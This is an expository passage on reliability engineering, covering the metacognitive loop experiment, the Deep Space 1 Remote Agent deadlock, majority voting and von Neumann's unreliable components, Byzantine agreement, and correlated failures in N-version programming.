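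Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006), in *The metacognitive loop I*, measured the effect of such a monitor, which neither Minsky nor Singh had done. Their worker was a learning program that moved around a grid of 64 squares with rewards in two opposite corners. It used Q-learning, which stores an estimated value Q for each possible move from each square and updates it after the move:

Q ← Q + α(r + γM − Q)

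Here r is the reward received and M is the highest value stored for any move from the new square. The learning rate α was 0.5, and γ, which makes later rewards count for less, was 0.9. The program usually made the move with the highest value but moved at random 5 per cent of the time. After 10,000 moves, the researchers changed the rewards and let the program continue. They tested 22 changes, with 20 runs of each, and measured performance as a share of the best possible average reward.

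| Version | Response to trouble | Average performance after the change |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | Keeps learning as before | 0.530 |
| Simple monitor | Discards everything learned after three unexpected rewards in a row | 0.545 |
| Sensitive monitor | Does the same, but also counts slow or falling rewards as trouble | 0.546 |
| Steady exploration | Moves at random 80 per cent of the time for 2,000 moves | 0.510 |
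| Decaying exploration | Starts at 80 per cent random moves and returns gradually to 5 per cent | 0.526 |
| Graded monitor | Estimates how serious the trouble is, then either explores more or starts again | 0.567 |

The best monitor improved average performance by about 7 per cent. The benefit was largest after big changes. When rewards of 19 and 21 swapped places, the old routes were still good, and the simple monitor lowered performance by discarding them. The length of the test also mattered, since steady exploration had the worst average overall but reached 0.70 over the last 2,000 moves, against 0.60 with no monitor, because the program had learned more about its new surroundings.

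The simple monitor was also slow to detect some of the largest changes. Suppose the reward in a corner changes from 10 to −10. With α at 0.5 and no further reward to count, one visit lowers the stored value of the move into that corner from 10 to 0, and another lowers it to −5. The program then avoids the corner, so the third surprise needed to trigger the monitor may take a long time to come.

According to Anderson and colleagues, such a monitor improves performance when DV > FI, ignoring the resources needed to run it. D is the number of real problems it detects, V the average gain from responding to one, F the number of false alarms and I the average loss from each. If a useful response gains 300 points and an unnecessary one loses 100, the monitor helps as long as it raises fewer than three false alarms for each real detection. The experiments favoured monitoring, because every run contained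 a change to detect. The researchers also designed the later monitors after seeing how earlier ones did on the same 22 changes, so the 7 per cent may not carry over to other tasks. *Toward Domain-Neutral Human-Level Metacognition*, a later paper on the loop, describes a more general version with three structured vocabularies for classifying anomalies and responses, and applies it to a simulated autonomous vehicle.

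### The Remote Agent

In May 1999 NASA let an AI system control Deep Space 1, a spacecraft launched in October 1998 to test new technology. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes the system's three main parts. A planner turned mission goals into sequences of tasks. An executive, written with programming tools that Gat had developed, carried out the plan by commanding the spacecraft's systems. A diagnosis program called Livingstone monitored the spacecraft, identified failures and suggested recovery actions to the executive.

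The executive had its own monitor. Two tasks might need opposite things, such as the camera on and the camera off, so each task had to lock a condition in a table before bringing it about. A background program, or daemon, compared this table with a database of what was currently true on board. If a locked condition stopped holding, the daemon had to make sure the tasks relying on it were interrupted. As a safety net outside the Remote Agent, a single command from the ground or from the spacecraft's fault protection could switch off the whole experiment. In all these arrangements, one part checked or could stop another, but not the other way round.

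The Remote Agent took control on 17 May. By seven the next morning it had met 70 per cent of its objectives, but then it failed to carry out an expected command. The executive had stopped, although the spacecraft and the rest of the Remote Agent were healthy. The cause was a deadlock, in which two tasks each wait for something that only the other can provide. It arose like this:

1. Task A checks a counter to see whether task B has sent a new signal. B has not, so A prepares to sleep until one arrives.
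2. Before A falls asleep, B sends its signal and begins to wait for A's reply.
3. A has already made its check, so it falls asleep without registering the signal.
4. A now waits for another signal from B, while B waits for a reply that A can send only after waking.

The remedy is to make the check and the start of sleep a single step that no other task can interrupt. The team found the fault that afternoon, and on Friday a six-hour run met the remaining objectives. The team wrote a correction, but mission managers decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough and the deadlock was very unlikely to recur.

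More than 300 hours of system-level testing had not produced this deadlock, and would not have ruled it out even if the tests had matched flight conditions. After 300 hours without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about one per 100 hours. At that rate, a two-day experiment would still have a 38 per cent chance of failing.

Two years earlier, a NASA group had found the same kind of error elsewhere in the executive. In April and May 1997, the group analysed part of the code with SPIN, a model checker, a program that explores every possible behaviour of a simplified model of a system. Reducing about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model took 12 person-weeks. Checking the model took about another week and revealed five errors. In one of them, the daemon could find the table consistent and start to sleep just as a condition failed, and so miss the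 problem it was there to detect. The fault that later stopped the executive in flight followed the same pattern, but it was in code written after the 1997 analysis.

After the flight, the group tested whether its methods could have found the deadlock in advance. Its members knew only that the failure involved communication between a planner process and an executive process. Starting on Friday afternoon, some of them picked out about 700 suspicious lines of code. Others modelled these lines in Java and checked the model with Java PathFinder, a tool that translated Java programs into SPIN's language. By Sunday morning they had found the deadlock. The test was not completely blind, because people on both teams recognised the pattern from 1997. Still, it showed that once people had narrowed the search, model checking could find an error that hundreds of hours of testing had missed.

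Havelund and colleagues say the 1997 analysis led directly to Java PathFinder, which they built because translating the code by hand had taken so long. The link to runtime verification is less direct. Model checking explores the possible behaviours of a model, usually before the system is in use, while runtime verification checks what a system does as it runs. Their paper presents the Remote Agent as a reason for model checking and does not mention runtime verification. In 2001, Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roşu, both then at NASA's Ames Research Center, organised the first workshop on runtime verification. There they presented Java PathExplorer, a tool that checks the trace of a running Java program against written requirements. The Remote Agent work thus contributed people and experience to the new field, but a group at the University of Pennsylvania had already developed a similar approach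 by 1999.

There is no documented influence from Minsky in this line of work. Havelund and colleagues do not mention him, and they describe most of the errors they found as classic mistakes in programs that run several tasks at once, which are familiar from operating systems. Anderson and colleagues do not present the metacognitive loop as derived from the B-brain. They extend an idea from John McCarthy, another founder of AI, about how easily a reasoning program can accept changes to its knowledge, and draw on psychological studies of how students judge which material is hard to learn.

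## How reliable is a group of unreliable parts that vote or test one another?

The grid experiments on the metacognitive loop measured the benefit of monitoring for only one small program. Between the 1950s and the 1980s, mathematicians and computer engineers found general results on the reliability of groups of equal parts that vote or test each other. Most of these results assume that parts fail independently, meaning that one part's failure does not change the chance that another will fail. Real parts often fail together, so designers should usually expect lower reliability than these results predict.

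### A majority of three

Suppose the drone has three flight computers that do the same calculation and vote on the result. Each computer has a probability p of failing during a flight. The group fails if two or three computers fail. There are three possible pairs, and the probability that a particular pair fails while the third computer works is p²(1 − p). The probability that all three fail is p³. The total is

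3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If p is 0.01, a single computer fails on one flight in 100, while the group's probability of failure is 0.000298, or about one flight in 3,400. For small p, the group's probability of failure is close to 3p², so making each computer a tenth as likely to fail makes the group about a hundredth as likely to fail.

Voting makes failure more likely when each computer fails more than half the time. If three computers each fail independently with probability p, the majority fails with probability 3p² − 2p³. Voting therefore reduces the probability of failure by p − (3p² − 2p³) = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is positive when p is below one half and negative when p is above it. If each computer fails on 60 per cent of flights, the majority fails on 64.8 per cent, because voting makes the more common outcome even more common.

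Nobody would install a computer that fails on most flights, but any computer reaches that point if it runs for long enough without repair. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, studied this problem for space and military computers that nobody could repair during use. If a computer fails at a constant rate and lasts for a time T on average, the probability that it is still working at time t is e^(−t/T). The formula for a majority of three then gives these figures:

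| Running time | One computer has failed | The majority of three has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 T | 9.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 T | 39.3% | 34.3% |
| 0.69 T | 50% | 50% |
| T | 63.2% | 69.4% |
| 2 T | 86.5% | 95.0% |

A group of three voting computers lasts, on average, only five-sixths as long as a single computer. Triplication makes a machine much more reliable early on but less reliable later, so it suits a drone that engineers inspect after every flight better than a spacecraft on a long voyage.

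For long missions, Lyons and Vanderkulk proposed voting on smaller units. The designer divides the computer into modules, makes three copies of each, and takes a vote after every module. The machine fails only if two copies of the same module fail, so it can survive many failures in different modules. A single computer has a 37 per cent chance of running for its average lifetime without failing. Dividing it into 60 triplicated modules raises that to 95 per cent, as long as the voters never fail.

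### When the voter can fail

If a single voter fails with probability v, and its failure always ruins the output, the group fails with probability

v + (1 − v)(3p² − 2p³)

If each of three computers fails with probability 0.01 and the voter that compares their answers fails with probability 0.001, the group fails with probability 0.0013, more than four times the figure for a perfect voter. If the voter's failure probability is also 0.01, the group fails slightly more often than a single computer. The voter therefore has to be much more reliable than the computers. This is often possible because comparing three answers is much simpler than calculating one.

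Designers can also triplicate the voters, so that each copy of the next module has its own voter. A failed voter then spoils the input of only one copy, and the next vote corrects the result. The last vote is an exception, because a motor takes a single command and no later vote can correct a mistake in choosing it.

Triplicated voters still add equipment that can fail, so dividing a machine into ever smaller modules eventually makes it less reliable. Lyons and Vanderkulk showed that the best modules are about as large as the voting circuits that feed them. In their example, the voting circuits for each module have a 0.999 probability of working throughout the mission. The best design has about 1,000 modules and a 98.8 per cent chance of surviving, but it needs about six times as much equipment as the original computer. A design with 67 modules gets most of the benefit, with a 95 per cent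 chance of surviving and 3.2 times as much equipment as the original.

### Von Neumann's unreliable organs

Lyons and Vanderkulk dealt with parts that fail permanently. Ten years earlier, in five lectures at the California Institute of Technology, the mathematician John von Neumann had considered parts that make occasional random mistakes. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), he asked whether a machine could be reliable if every part, including every voter, had some probability ε of giving the wrong output each time it acted. He called the parts organs because his model was meant to cover both electrical relays and simplified nerve cells.

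Reliability is harder to maintain in long calculations because errors accumulate. Suppose a part stores a yes or no by copying it at every step, with a 1 per cent chance of reversing it each time. After 100 steps, the probability that the stored value is right is 57 per cent. After 1,000 steps, it is almost exactly 50 per cent.

Von Neumann's remedy was the majority organ, which has three input lines and one output. Suppose each input is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. The majority of the inputs is then wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The organ itself reverses the result with probability ε, so the output is wrong with probability

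ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The output of one layer of organs becomes the input of the next, so the formula applies again. With ε at 1 per cent, the error settles at about 1.03 per cent, however many layers there are. It cannot fall below 1 per cent, because nothing corrects the last organ.

Majority voting stops improving signals when ε, the chance that the majority organ itself errs, reaches 1/6. If each input is right with probability 0.5 + d, where d is small, a perfect organ raises this to about 0.5 + 1.5d. The organ's own errors then multiply the advantage by 1 − 2ε, so the signal improves only if 1.5(1 − 2ε) is greater than 1, which requires ε to be less than 1/6. At or above that threshold, voting degrades every signal that is right more than half the time, even though a perfect voter would improve it. With ε at 20 per cent, for example, an error rate of 20 per cent grows to 26, 30 and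 then 33 per cent over successive rounds, and approaches 50.

Preserving a signal is easier than computing with it. In a computation, the three inputs of an organ may carry different information, so their errors can add up instead of cancelling. Von Neumann therefore alternated computing layers with correcting layers. He could prove that this worked only when ε was below 0.73 per cent. Each further step in the calculation also triples the number of organs, so a calculation 160 steps long would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ of them, somewhat more than his estimate of the number of electrons in the universe.

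His second method, multiplexing, grows much more slowly. It replaces each line with a bundle of N lines and each organ with a row of N organs. A bundle means yes if at least 93 per cent of its lines are on, and no if at most 7 per cent are on. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. Errors still accumulate as the machine computes, so further organs restore each bundle after every operation. In the version with majority organs, the machine splits and scrambles the lines and feeds them to the organs in groups of three. If 90 per cent of the lines are on before this step, about 97 per cent are on afterward.

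The scrambling keeps errors independent. Lines that split from the same source carry the same errors, so an organ that received three of them would pass those errors on. Von Neumann warned that without scrambling, a machine with feedback could store its errors and repeat them.

For detailed calculations, von Neumann used an organ that was easier to analyse. Its output is on unless both of its inputs are on. With this organ, the method tolerates a malfunction probability per organ, ε, of up to about 1.07 per cent. If ε is 0.5 per cent, the chance that one multiplexed operation malfunctions is about 3 per cent for bundles of 1,000 lines, a few in a million for 5,000 lines, and a few in ten billion for 10,000.

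Von Neumann applied these figures to a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting once every 5 microseconds. In eight hours the tubes act about 1.4 × 10¹³ times. To average eight hours between errors, the computer would need bundles of about 14,000 lines. Increasing the bundles by a quarter, to 17,500 lines, would make each operation about 1,600 times as reliable. He judged this impractical with the components of the time, though not necessarily with much smaller ones such as nerve cells. He thought it was unclear whether brains use anything like it.

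The figures also assume that an organ's error rate, ε, is constant and does not depend on time or earlier inputs, which he called "an unrealistic assumption." A real organ's error rate may change with its age, its surroundings and the signals it receives. He left the harder calculation to others.

### What later work proved about the limit

Von Neumann had shown that majority organs fail when each errs with probability 1/6. Hajek and Weller (1991) proved in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* that no other three-input part does better, at least in formulas. Formulas are circuits in which each gate (the modern name for von Neumann's organs) sends its output to only one other gate. Reliable computation here means that, for every input and however large the problem, the probability of a right answer exceeds one half by at least some fixed margin.

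Hajek and Weller's proof starts from the fact that a formula with many inputs must pass some of them through many gates, because L layers of three-input gates can take at most 3ᴸ inputs. They showed that when ε is 1/6 or more, no three-input gate preserves a signal better than a majority gate, and even majority gates lose the signal after enough layers. For any ε below 1/6, they showed how to construct formulas that compute reliably.

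That construction requires what the paper calls "reliably unreliable" gates, which err at exactly a known rate. If the designer knows only that the rate is no higher than ε, earlier work by Nicholas Pippenger guarantees success when ε is below about 8.4 per cent. Hajek and Weller could say only that the limit in that case lies between 8.4 per cent and 1/6.

Gates with more inputs can tolerate more errors. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, found the exact limit for formulas whose gates have any odd number of inputs k:

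1/2 − 2^(k−2) / (kC)

Here C is the number of ways to choose (k − 1)/2 things from k − 1. For k = 3, C is 2 and the limit is 1/6. Two-input gates need a separate argument because their inputs can tie. Evans and Pippenger (1998), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, found a limit of (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9 per cent, for the two-input gate that von Neumann used in his bundles. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) extended this to formulas made from any two-input gates.

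Most real circuits are not formulas, because one gate often feeds several others. For these, mathematicians know an error rate at which reliable computation becomes impossible, but it is higher than the limit for formulas:

| Inputs per gate | Exact limit for formulas | Error rate at which every circuit fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.9% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 21.1% |
| 5 | 23.3% | 27.6% |
| 7 | 27.1% | 31.1% |

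The last column comes from an argument about information. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) explains that a gate with error rate ε passes on at most (1 − 2ε)² of the information in a signal. A circuit can compensate by sending the signal along several paths, but with k inputs per gate, the number of paths grows by at most a factor of k per layer. If k(1 − 2ε)² is 1 or less, extra paths cannot make up for the loss. For three-input gates, this happens when ε reaches 21.1 per cent. Between 16.7 and 21.1 per cent, the two results do not settle whether a circuit that is not a formula could still work.

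The table compares gates with the same error rate, but a gate with more inputs is usually more complicated and may err more often. The limits also give little indication of how much of a circuit must be used for correction. Hajek and Weller noted that when ε is 0.1 per cent, von Neumann's approach works if about 31 per cent of the layers are for correction, while the best proof at the time showed only that some functions need at least 0.2 per cent.

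### Parts that test each other

The drone's planner, flight controller and camera computer do different jobs, so they cannot vote on an answer, but they could test each other. Preparata, Metze and Chien introduced the standard model of this kind of testing in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (1966; journal version 1967). They expected future computers to consist of chips complex enough to test one another.

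In their model, each unit tests certain other units and either passes or rejects them. The model assumes, optimistically, that a healthy unit never raises a false alarm or misses a fault. Its assumption about faulty units is more cautious: a faulty unit may give either verdict, whatever the condition of the unit it tests. The problem is to work out from all the verdicts which units are faulty, given that at most t of them are.

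Two units that test each other cannot always locate a single fault. If the planner and the controller reject each other, either could be faulty, and repeating the tests may only produce the same verdicts. The fault can be located only if the faulty unit passes the healthy one. For example, if the planner rejects the controller but the controller passes the planner, the controller must be faulty, because a healthy controller would have rejected a faulty planner.

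With a third unit, it is always possible to locate a single fault, and three tests are enough. Unit A tests B, B tests C, and C tests A:

| Faulty unit | A's verdict on B | B's verdict on C | C's verdict on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A | Either | Pass | Reject |
| B | Reject | Either | Pass |
| C | Pass | Reject | Either |

Each set of verdicts fits at most one row. A pass followed by a rejection around the ring identifies the faulty unit. If B passes C and C rejects A, then A is faulty, because if C were faulty, B would be healthy and would have rejected it. Three rejections fit no row, so at least two units must be faulty.

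Two faults can also make the ring's diagnosis wrong. Suppose A and B are both faulty, A passes B, and B rejects C, while C correctly rejects A. A fault in C alone could produce the same verdicts, so the rule identifies C, the only healthy unit, as faulty. If each unit is faulty with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of two or more faults is 3p² − 2p³, the same as for three units that vote by majority. With diagnosis, though, engineers can replace the faulty unit before a second one fails.

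Preparata and colleagues proved that a system can identify up to t faulty units at once only if it has at least 2t + 1 units and each is tested by at least t others. To see why 2t units are too few, suppose they form two groups of t, and each unit passes the members of its own group and rejects those of the other. The test results would be the same whichever group was faulty.

The second condition concerns a unit with fewer than t testers. If all of those testers are faulty, their verdicts are worthless. The number of faulty units is then at most t whether the unit itself is healthy or faulty, so no verdict can settle which it is.

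These two conditions are necessary but not always sufficient. Hakimi and Amin (1974), in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems*, showed that they are sufficient if no two units test each other. Suppose A and B test each other, A also tests C, and C tests nobody. This meets both conditions for one fault, since there are three units and each has a tester. But if A and B reject each other and A passes C, either A or B could be faulty. If C also tested A, the result would show which one. Three tests are therefore better arranged in a ring, with A testing B, B testing C and C testing A, than with two units testing each other.

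A system that tolerates more faults needs many more tests. To identify six faulty units at once, the smallest design has 13 units, each testing six others, for a total of 78 tests. If it is enough to find one faulty unit, replace it and test again, the same 13 units need only 23 tests. Arranging the units in a single ring reduces this to 17 tests but requires 17 units.

All of these designs assume a trusted reader, a person or machine outside the group that receives every verdict unaltered and uses them to diagnose the faults. A technician at the depot could do this for a drone on the ground. In flight, the reader would have to be another computer, and a fault in it could invalidate the whole diagnosis.

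### Agreement without a trusted reader

Alternatively, every unit can collect the verdicts and work out the answer itself. A faulty unit could then report opposite verdicts to different units, so healthy units might reach different conclusions. Voting has a similar weakness. Three healthy flight computers give the same answer only if they start from the same data, and a faulty altimeter might send each a different height.

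Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, described this as a story about generals who surround a city and communicate by messenger. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, but some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. A solution must meet two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, they obey the order that the commander sent.

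In a machine, the commander can be a sensor, the lieutenants are the computers that use its data, and the traitors are faulty parts. A part can act like a traitor without intending to deceive. If a faulty sensor outputs a voltage between the levels for 0 and 1, one computer may read it as 0 and another as 1, even if both use the same wire.

Three parts cannot guarantee agreement when one may be faulty and healthy computers must obey a healthy sensor. Suppose a sensor sends "climb" or "descend" to computers A and B, which tell each other what they received. In the first case, the sensor is healthy and sends "climb" to both, but B is faulty and tells A that it received "descend". A has to climb, because the sensor is healthy. In the second case, the sensor is faulty and sends "climb" to A and "descend" to B, and B reports this truthfully. A receives the same messages in both cases, so it has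 to climb in both. By the same reasoning, B has to descend whenever the sensor sends it "descend", so in the second case the two healthy computers do opposite things.

A fourth part solves the problem. The sensor sends its value to computers A, B and C, each computer passes the value it received to the other two, and each takes the majority of its three values. If C is faulty and the sensor is healthy, A and B each have at least two copies of the correct value, so both choose it. If the sensor is the one faulty part, the computers relay its values correctly, so they all have the same three values and make the same choice, provided they agree on a default for when there is no majority.

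In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 parts to cope with f faulty ones. Lamport and colleagues prove this by reducing larger groups to the case of three. If 3f parts could cope with f faults, three computers could each simulate f of them. One faulty computer would corrupt at most f of the simulated parts, so the three computers could cope with one fault, which is impossible.

The number of messages also grows quickly. With the basic method, getting one value to every part takes 9 messages among 4 parts, 156 among 7, and 3,609 among 10. The method also assumes that messages arrive correctly and that each receiver can identify the sender and detect when an expected message is missing. In practice, detecting a missing message requires time limits.

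The extra parts can fail too. If each part fails independently with probability 0.01, the chance of having more faults than the group can handle is:

| Faults the group can handle | Parts with a trusted voter or reader | Chance of more faults | Parts without one | Chance of more faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 4 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 7 | 1 in 29,000 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 10 | 1 in 500,000 |

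Adding a fourth part to a group of three protects against one part that sends conflicting messages, but it also roughly doubles the chance that two parts fail. The fourth part is worth adding if conflicting messages are common, but not if faulty parts nearly always fall silent or send everyone the same wrong value.

Digital signatures remove the need for 3f + 1 parts, so three parts are enough to cope with one fault. If each part signs its messages and no other part can forge or alter them, a faulty computer cannot misreport what the sensor sent. When A and B compare signed orders from a faulty sensor, its signature appears on both "climb" and "descend". This shows that the sensor is faulty, and both can follow the same default.

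Parts can agree on a value that is wrong. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty sensor may supply meaningless data, so a machine needs several sensors for important measurements as well as several computers. The computers can then agree on each sensor's reading and take the middle value. But if two barometers share the same error, every computer will agree on the wrong altitude.

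## Why do separately built parts make the same mistakes?

If one of three identical flight computers has a broken circuit, the other two can outvote it. But if all three run the same program, they share its mistakes, and the voter passes on the wrong answer. In the late 1970s Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed a remedy called N-version programming, in which several people or teams separately write their own version of a program from the same specification. The machine runs all the versions on the same inputs and votes on their answers.

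The benefit of building several versions depends on how often they fail together. If two versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million. Some supporters therefore thought each version would need less testing. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention a proposal to buy software by mail order from hobbyists.

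Industry already used a simpler form with two programs. On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs controlled the wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. Neither system had to work out which program was right, but both would miss a mistake that their two programs shared.

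### The Knight–Leveson experiment

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students, nine at Virginia and 18 at Irvine, the specification for part of an imaginary anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 points from a radar, checks 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. For each input it produces 241 yes-or-no results, and Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any was wrong.

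The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have filtered out common mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

Most of the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. The worst failed 9,656 times, and the average was about 700. If failures were independent, one could multiply the failure rates of each of the 351 possible pairs and add up the results to estimate how often two or more programs would fail together. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the expected number at 127 inputs. The actual number was 1,255:

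| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Similar teaching does not explain the shared mistakes. In a first analysis, every fault found in more than one program occurred in programs from both universities. The programmer with the most experience in real-time systems, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as others.

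One shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point lies between the other two and zero if it lies at one end. More than one student forgot one of these cases. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed on every input that made the second fail.

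Four students made a different mistake by comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This works in exact arithmetic, but the cosine of a one-degree angle is 0.99985, so a computer with limited precision may treat it as equal to the cosine of zero. The fault made two or more of the four programs fail on the same input only eight times, so programs with the same fault don't always fail together.

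Voting still removed about 94 per cent of the failures. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson give an average failure rate of about 40 per million inputs for groups of three programs, compared with 700 for single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have averaged about one failure per million. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

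### The dispute with Avižienis

Avižienis and three former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued that the experiment had tested casual classroom programming. They said real N-version programming involves strict isolation between teams, a set protocol for questions and thorough testing. They also cited their own study at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages and found few identical faults.

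In their reply, Knight and Leveson say they followed Avižienis's published method and that their programs failed less often than those in the Los Angeles experiments that reported failure rates. The six-language study counted identical faults but did not test whether failures were independent. Different faults can also cause shared failures, and some of the faults that made the students' programs fail together were in unrelated parts of the code. Knight and Leveson add that the six-language study's 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ.

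Joseph also objected to Knight and Leveson's definition of failure. They counted a group as failing whenever most of its programs were wrong, even if the wrong answers differed and the voter could detect a problem. They replied that a system that produces no answer has still failed. That is right for a drone that needs a steering command immediately, but the A310 and the Swedish railway could respond safely to a disagreement. For machines like these, how often the programs agree on a wrong answer matters more.

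A NASA project provides the best evidence on whether a more careful process would have made failures independent. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes 20 versions of an aerospace program written by 60 programmers from four universities. Kelly took part, and Knight and Leveson say the development method was close to that of the six-language study. The average version failed on 0.6 per cent of inputs and the average group of three on 0.02 per cent, but the failures were again not independent.

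Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005) later reported more favourable results in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. They asked 34 teams of students in Hong Kong to write the same program as in the NASA project, which estimates a vehicle's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which may have failed. In 100,000 tests after acceptance, 30 versions never failed. Among the other four, one pair failed together on 25 inputs and another pair on 32. Cai and colleagues took this small overlap as support for N-version programming.

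Their figures only partly fit independence. If the four versions failed independently, their failure rates would predict about 63 shared failures, close to the actual total of 57. But the pair with 25 shared failures should have had only about eight, and a pair that should have had 17 had none. With so few imperfect versions, the experiment is a weak test. It also showed that some mistakes persist, since four Hong Kong teams forgot, before acceptance, to cut the sensor readings down to 12 bits, the same mistake 11 of the NASA teams had made 17 years earlier.

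Knight and Leveson had claimed only that failures were not independent for their particular problem. They thought it unsafe to rely on N-version programming for extremely high reliability, though they did not say that nobody should use it. Civil aviation, for example, requires a catastrophic failure rate of no more than about one per billion flying hours. A designer who reaches such a figure by multiplying the failure rates of separate programs may be wrong by a very large factor.

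### Why separate work is not enough

Two NASA researchers, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee, had already explained why programs can fail together even if their programmers never communicate. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), they imagine all the programs that people might write from a given specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of those programs that fail on it, which later writers call the difficulty of the input. A finished program may always succeed or always fail on x, so the uncertainty is about which program a team will write.

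If E[θ] is the average difficulty over all inputs the machine will receive, it is also the average failure rate of one program. When two teams work separately, the chance that both write programs that fail on a particular input x is θ(x)². The average chance that both fail is therefore E[θ²]. By the definition of variance,

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The second measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, and is positive unless practically all inputs are equally difficult. So when some inputs are harder than others, two separately written programs fail together more often, on average, than they would if their failures were independent.

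Suppose 99 per cent of a drone's landings are ordinary and every landing program handles them correctly. The other 1 per cent are in gusts between tall buildings, and one program in ten fails on each of these. The average program then fails on one landing in 1,000. Independence predicts that two programs will both fail on one landing in a million, but they actually both fail on one in 10,000:

- Chance that a landing is difficult: 0.01
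- Chance that both programs fail on a difficult landing: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01
- Chance that both fail on any landing: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

If the first program fails, the landing must be difficult, and the chance that the second program also fails rises from 0.1 per cent to 10 per cent. When three programs vote, the majority fails on 2.8 per cent of difficult landings, or about one in 3,600 of all landings. A drone with only one program fails 3.6 times as often. If failures were independent, it would fail more than 300 times as often as a drone that uses voting.

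Adding versions can even make the drone less reliable. If 60 per cent of programs fail on each difficult landing, a single program fails on 0.6 per cent of all landings and a majority of three fails on 0.65 per cent. As more programs are added, the majority's failure rate approaches 1 per cent, the share of landings that are difficult, because the majority is wrong on nearly all of them. Each program is right on 99.4 per cent of landings, so voting could not increase the failure rate if the programs failed independently.

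Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of difficulty, so they tried several plausible patterns. In one, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. Using five versions then reduces failures by a factor of about 100, but the factor would be more than 100,000 if the versions failed independently. Under this pattern, it takes 17 versions to get below one failure per billion inputs, compared with five if failures were independent.

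Nobody can use the theory to calculate a figure for a new project, because measuring θ requires a large collection of programs for the same task. The theory also describes averages, so a particular pair may do better or worse. It is useful in practice because it shows that keeping teams apart does not make their programs fail independently.

The same reasoning applies to hardware. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, extends an earlier model in which a component's chance of failing varies with its surroundings. If two altimeters each have a 10 per cent chance of icing up in freezing fog and no chance otherwise, and 1 per cent of flights meet freezing fog, both will fail on one flight in 10,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail on only one flight in a million.

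### Using different methods on purpose

If two teams find the same inputs difficult because they work in similar ways, it may help to make them work differently. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller developed this idea in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). They give each development method its own difficulty function. If one team uses method A and the other method B, the average chance that both programs fail is

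E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive if the inputs that are difficult for A also tend to be difficult for B. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, so two programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the landing example, suppose each method has difficulty with 1 per cent of landings, and one program in ten fails on those. If both methods have difficulty with the same landings, both programs fail on one landing in 10,000, as before. If only one in a hundred of A's difficult landings is also difficult for B, both programs fail on one landing in a million, as independence predicts. If no landing is difficult for both methods, the programs never fail together.

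Littlewood and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume a negative covariance in practice. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation for the programs in the Knight–Leveson experiment. They found a negative correlation in another experiment, but the data were rather contrived. Designers seldom know which inputs a method makes difficult, and a second, different method may also produce worse programs. Two poor programs with different weaknesses can fail together more often than two good programs with similar weaknesses.

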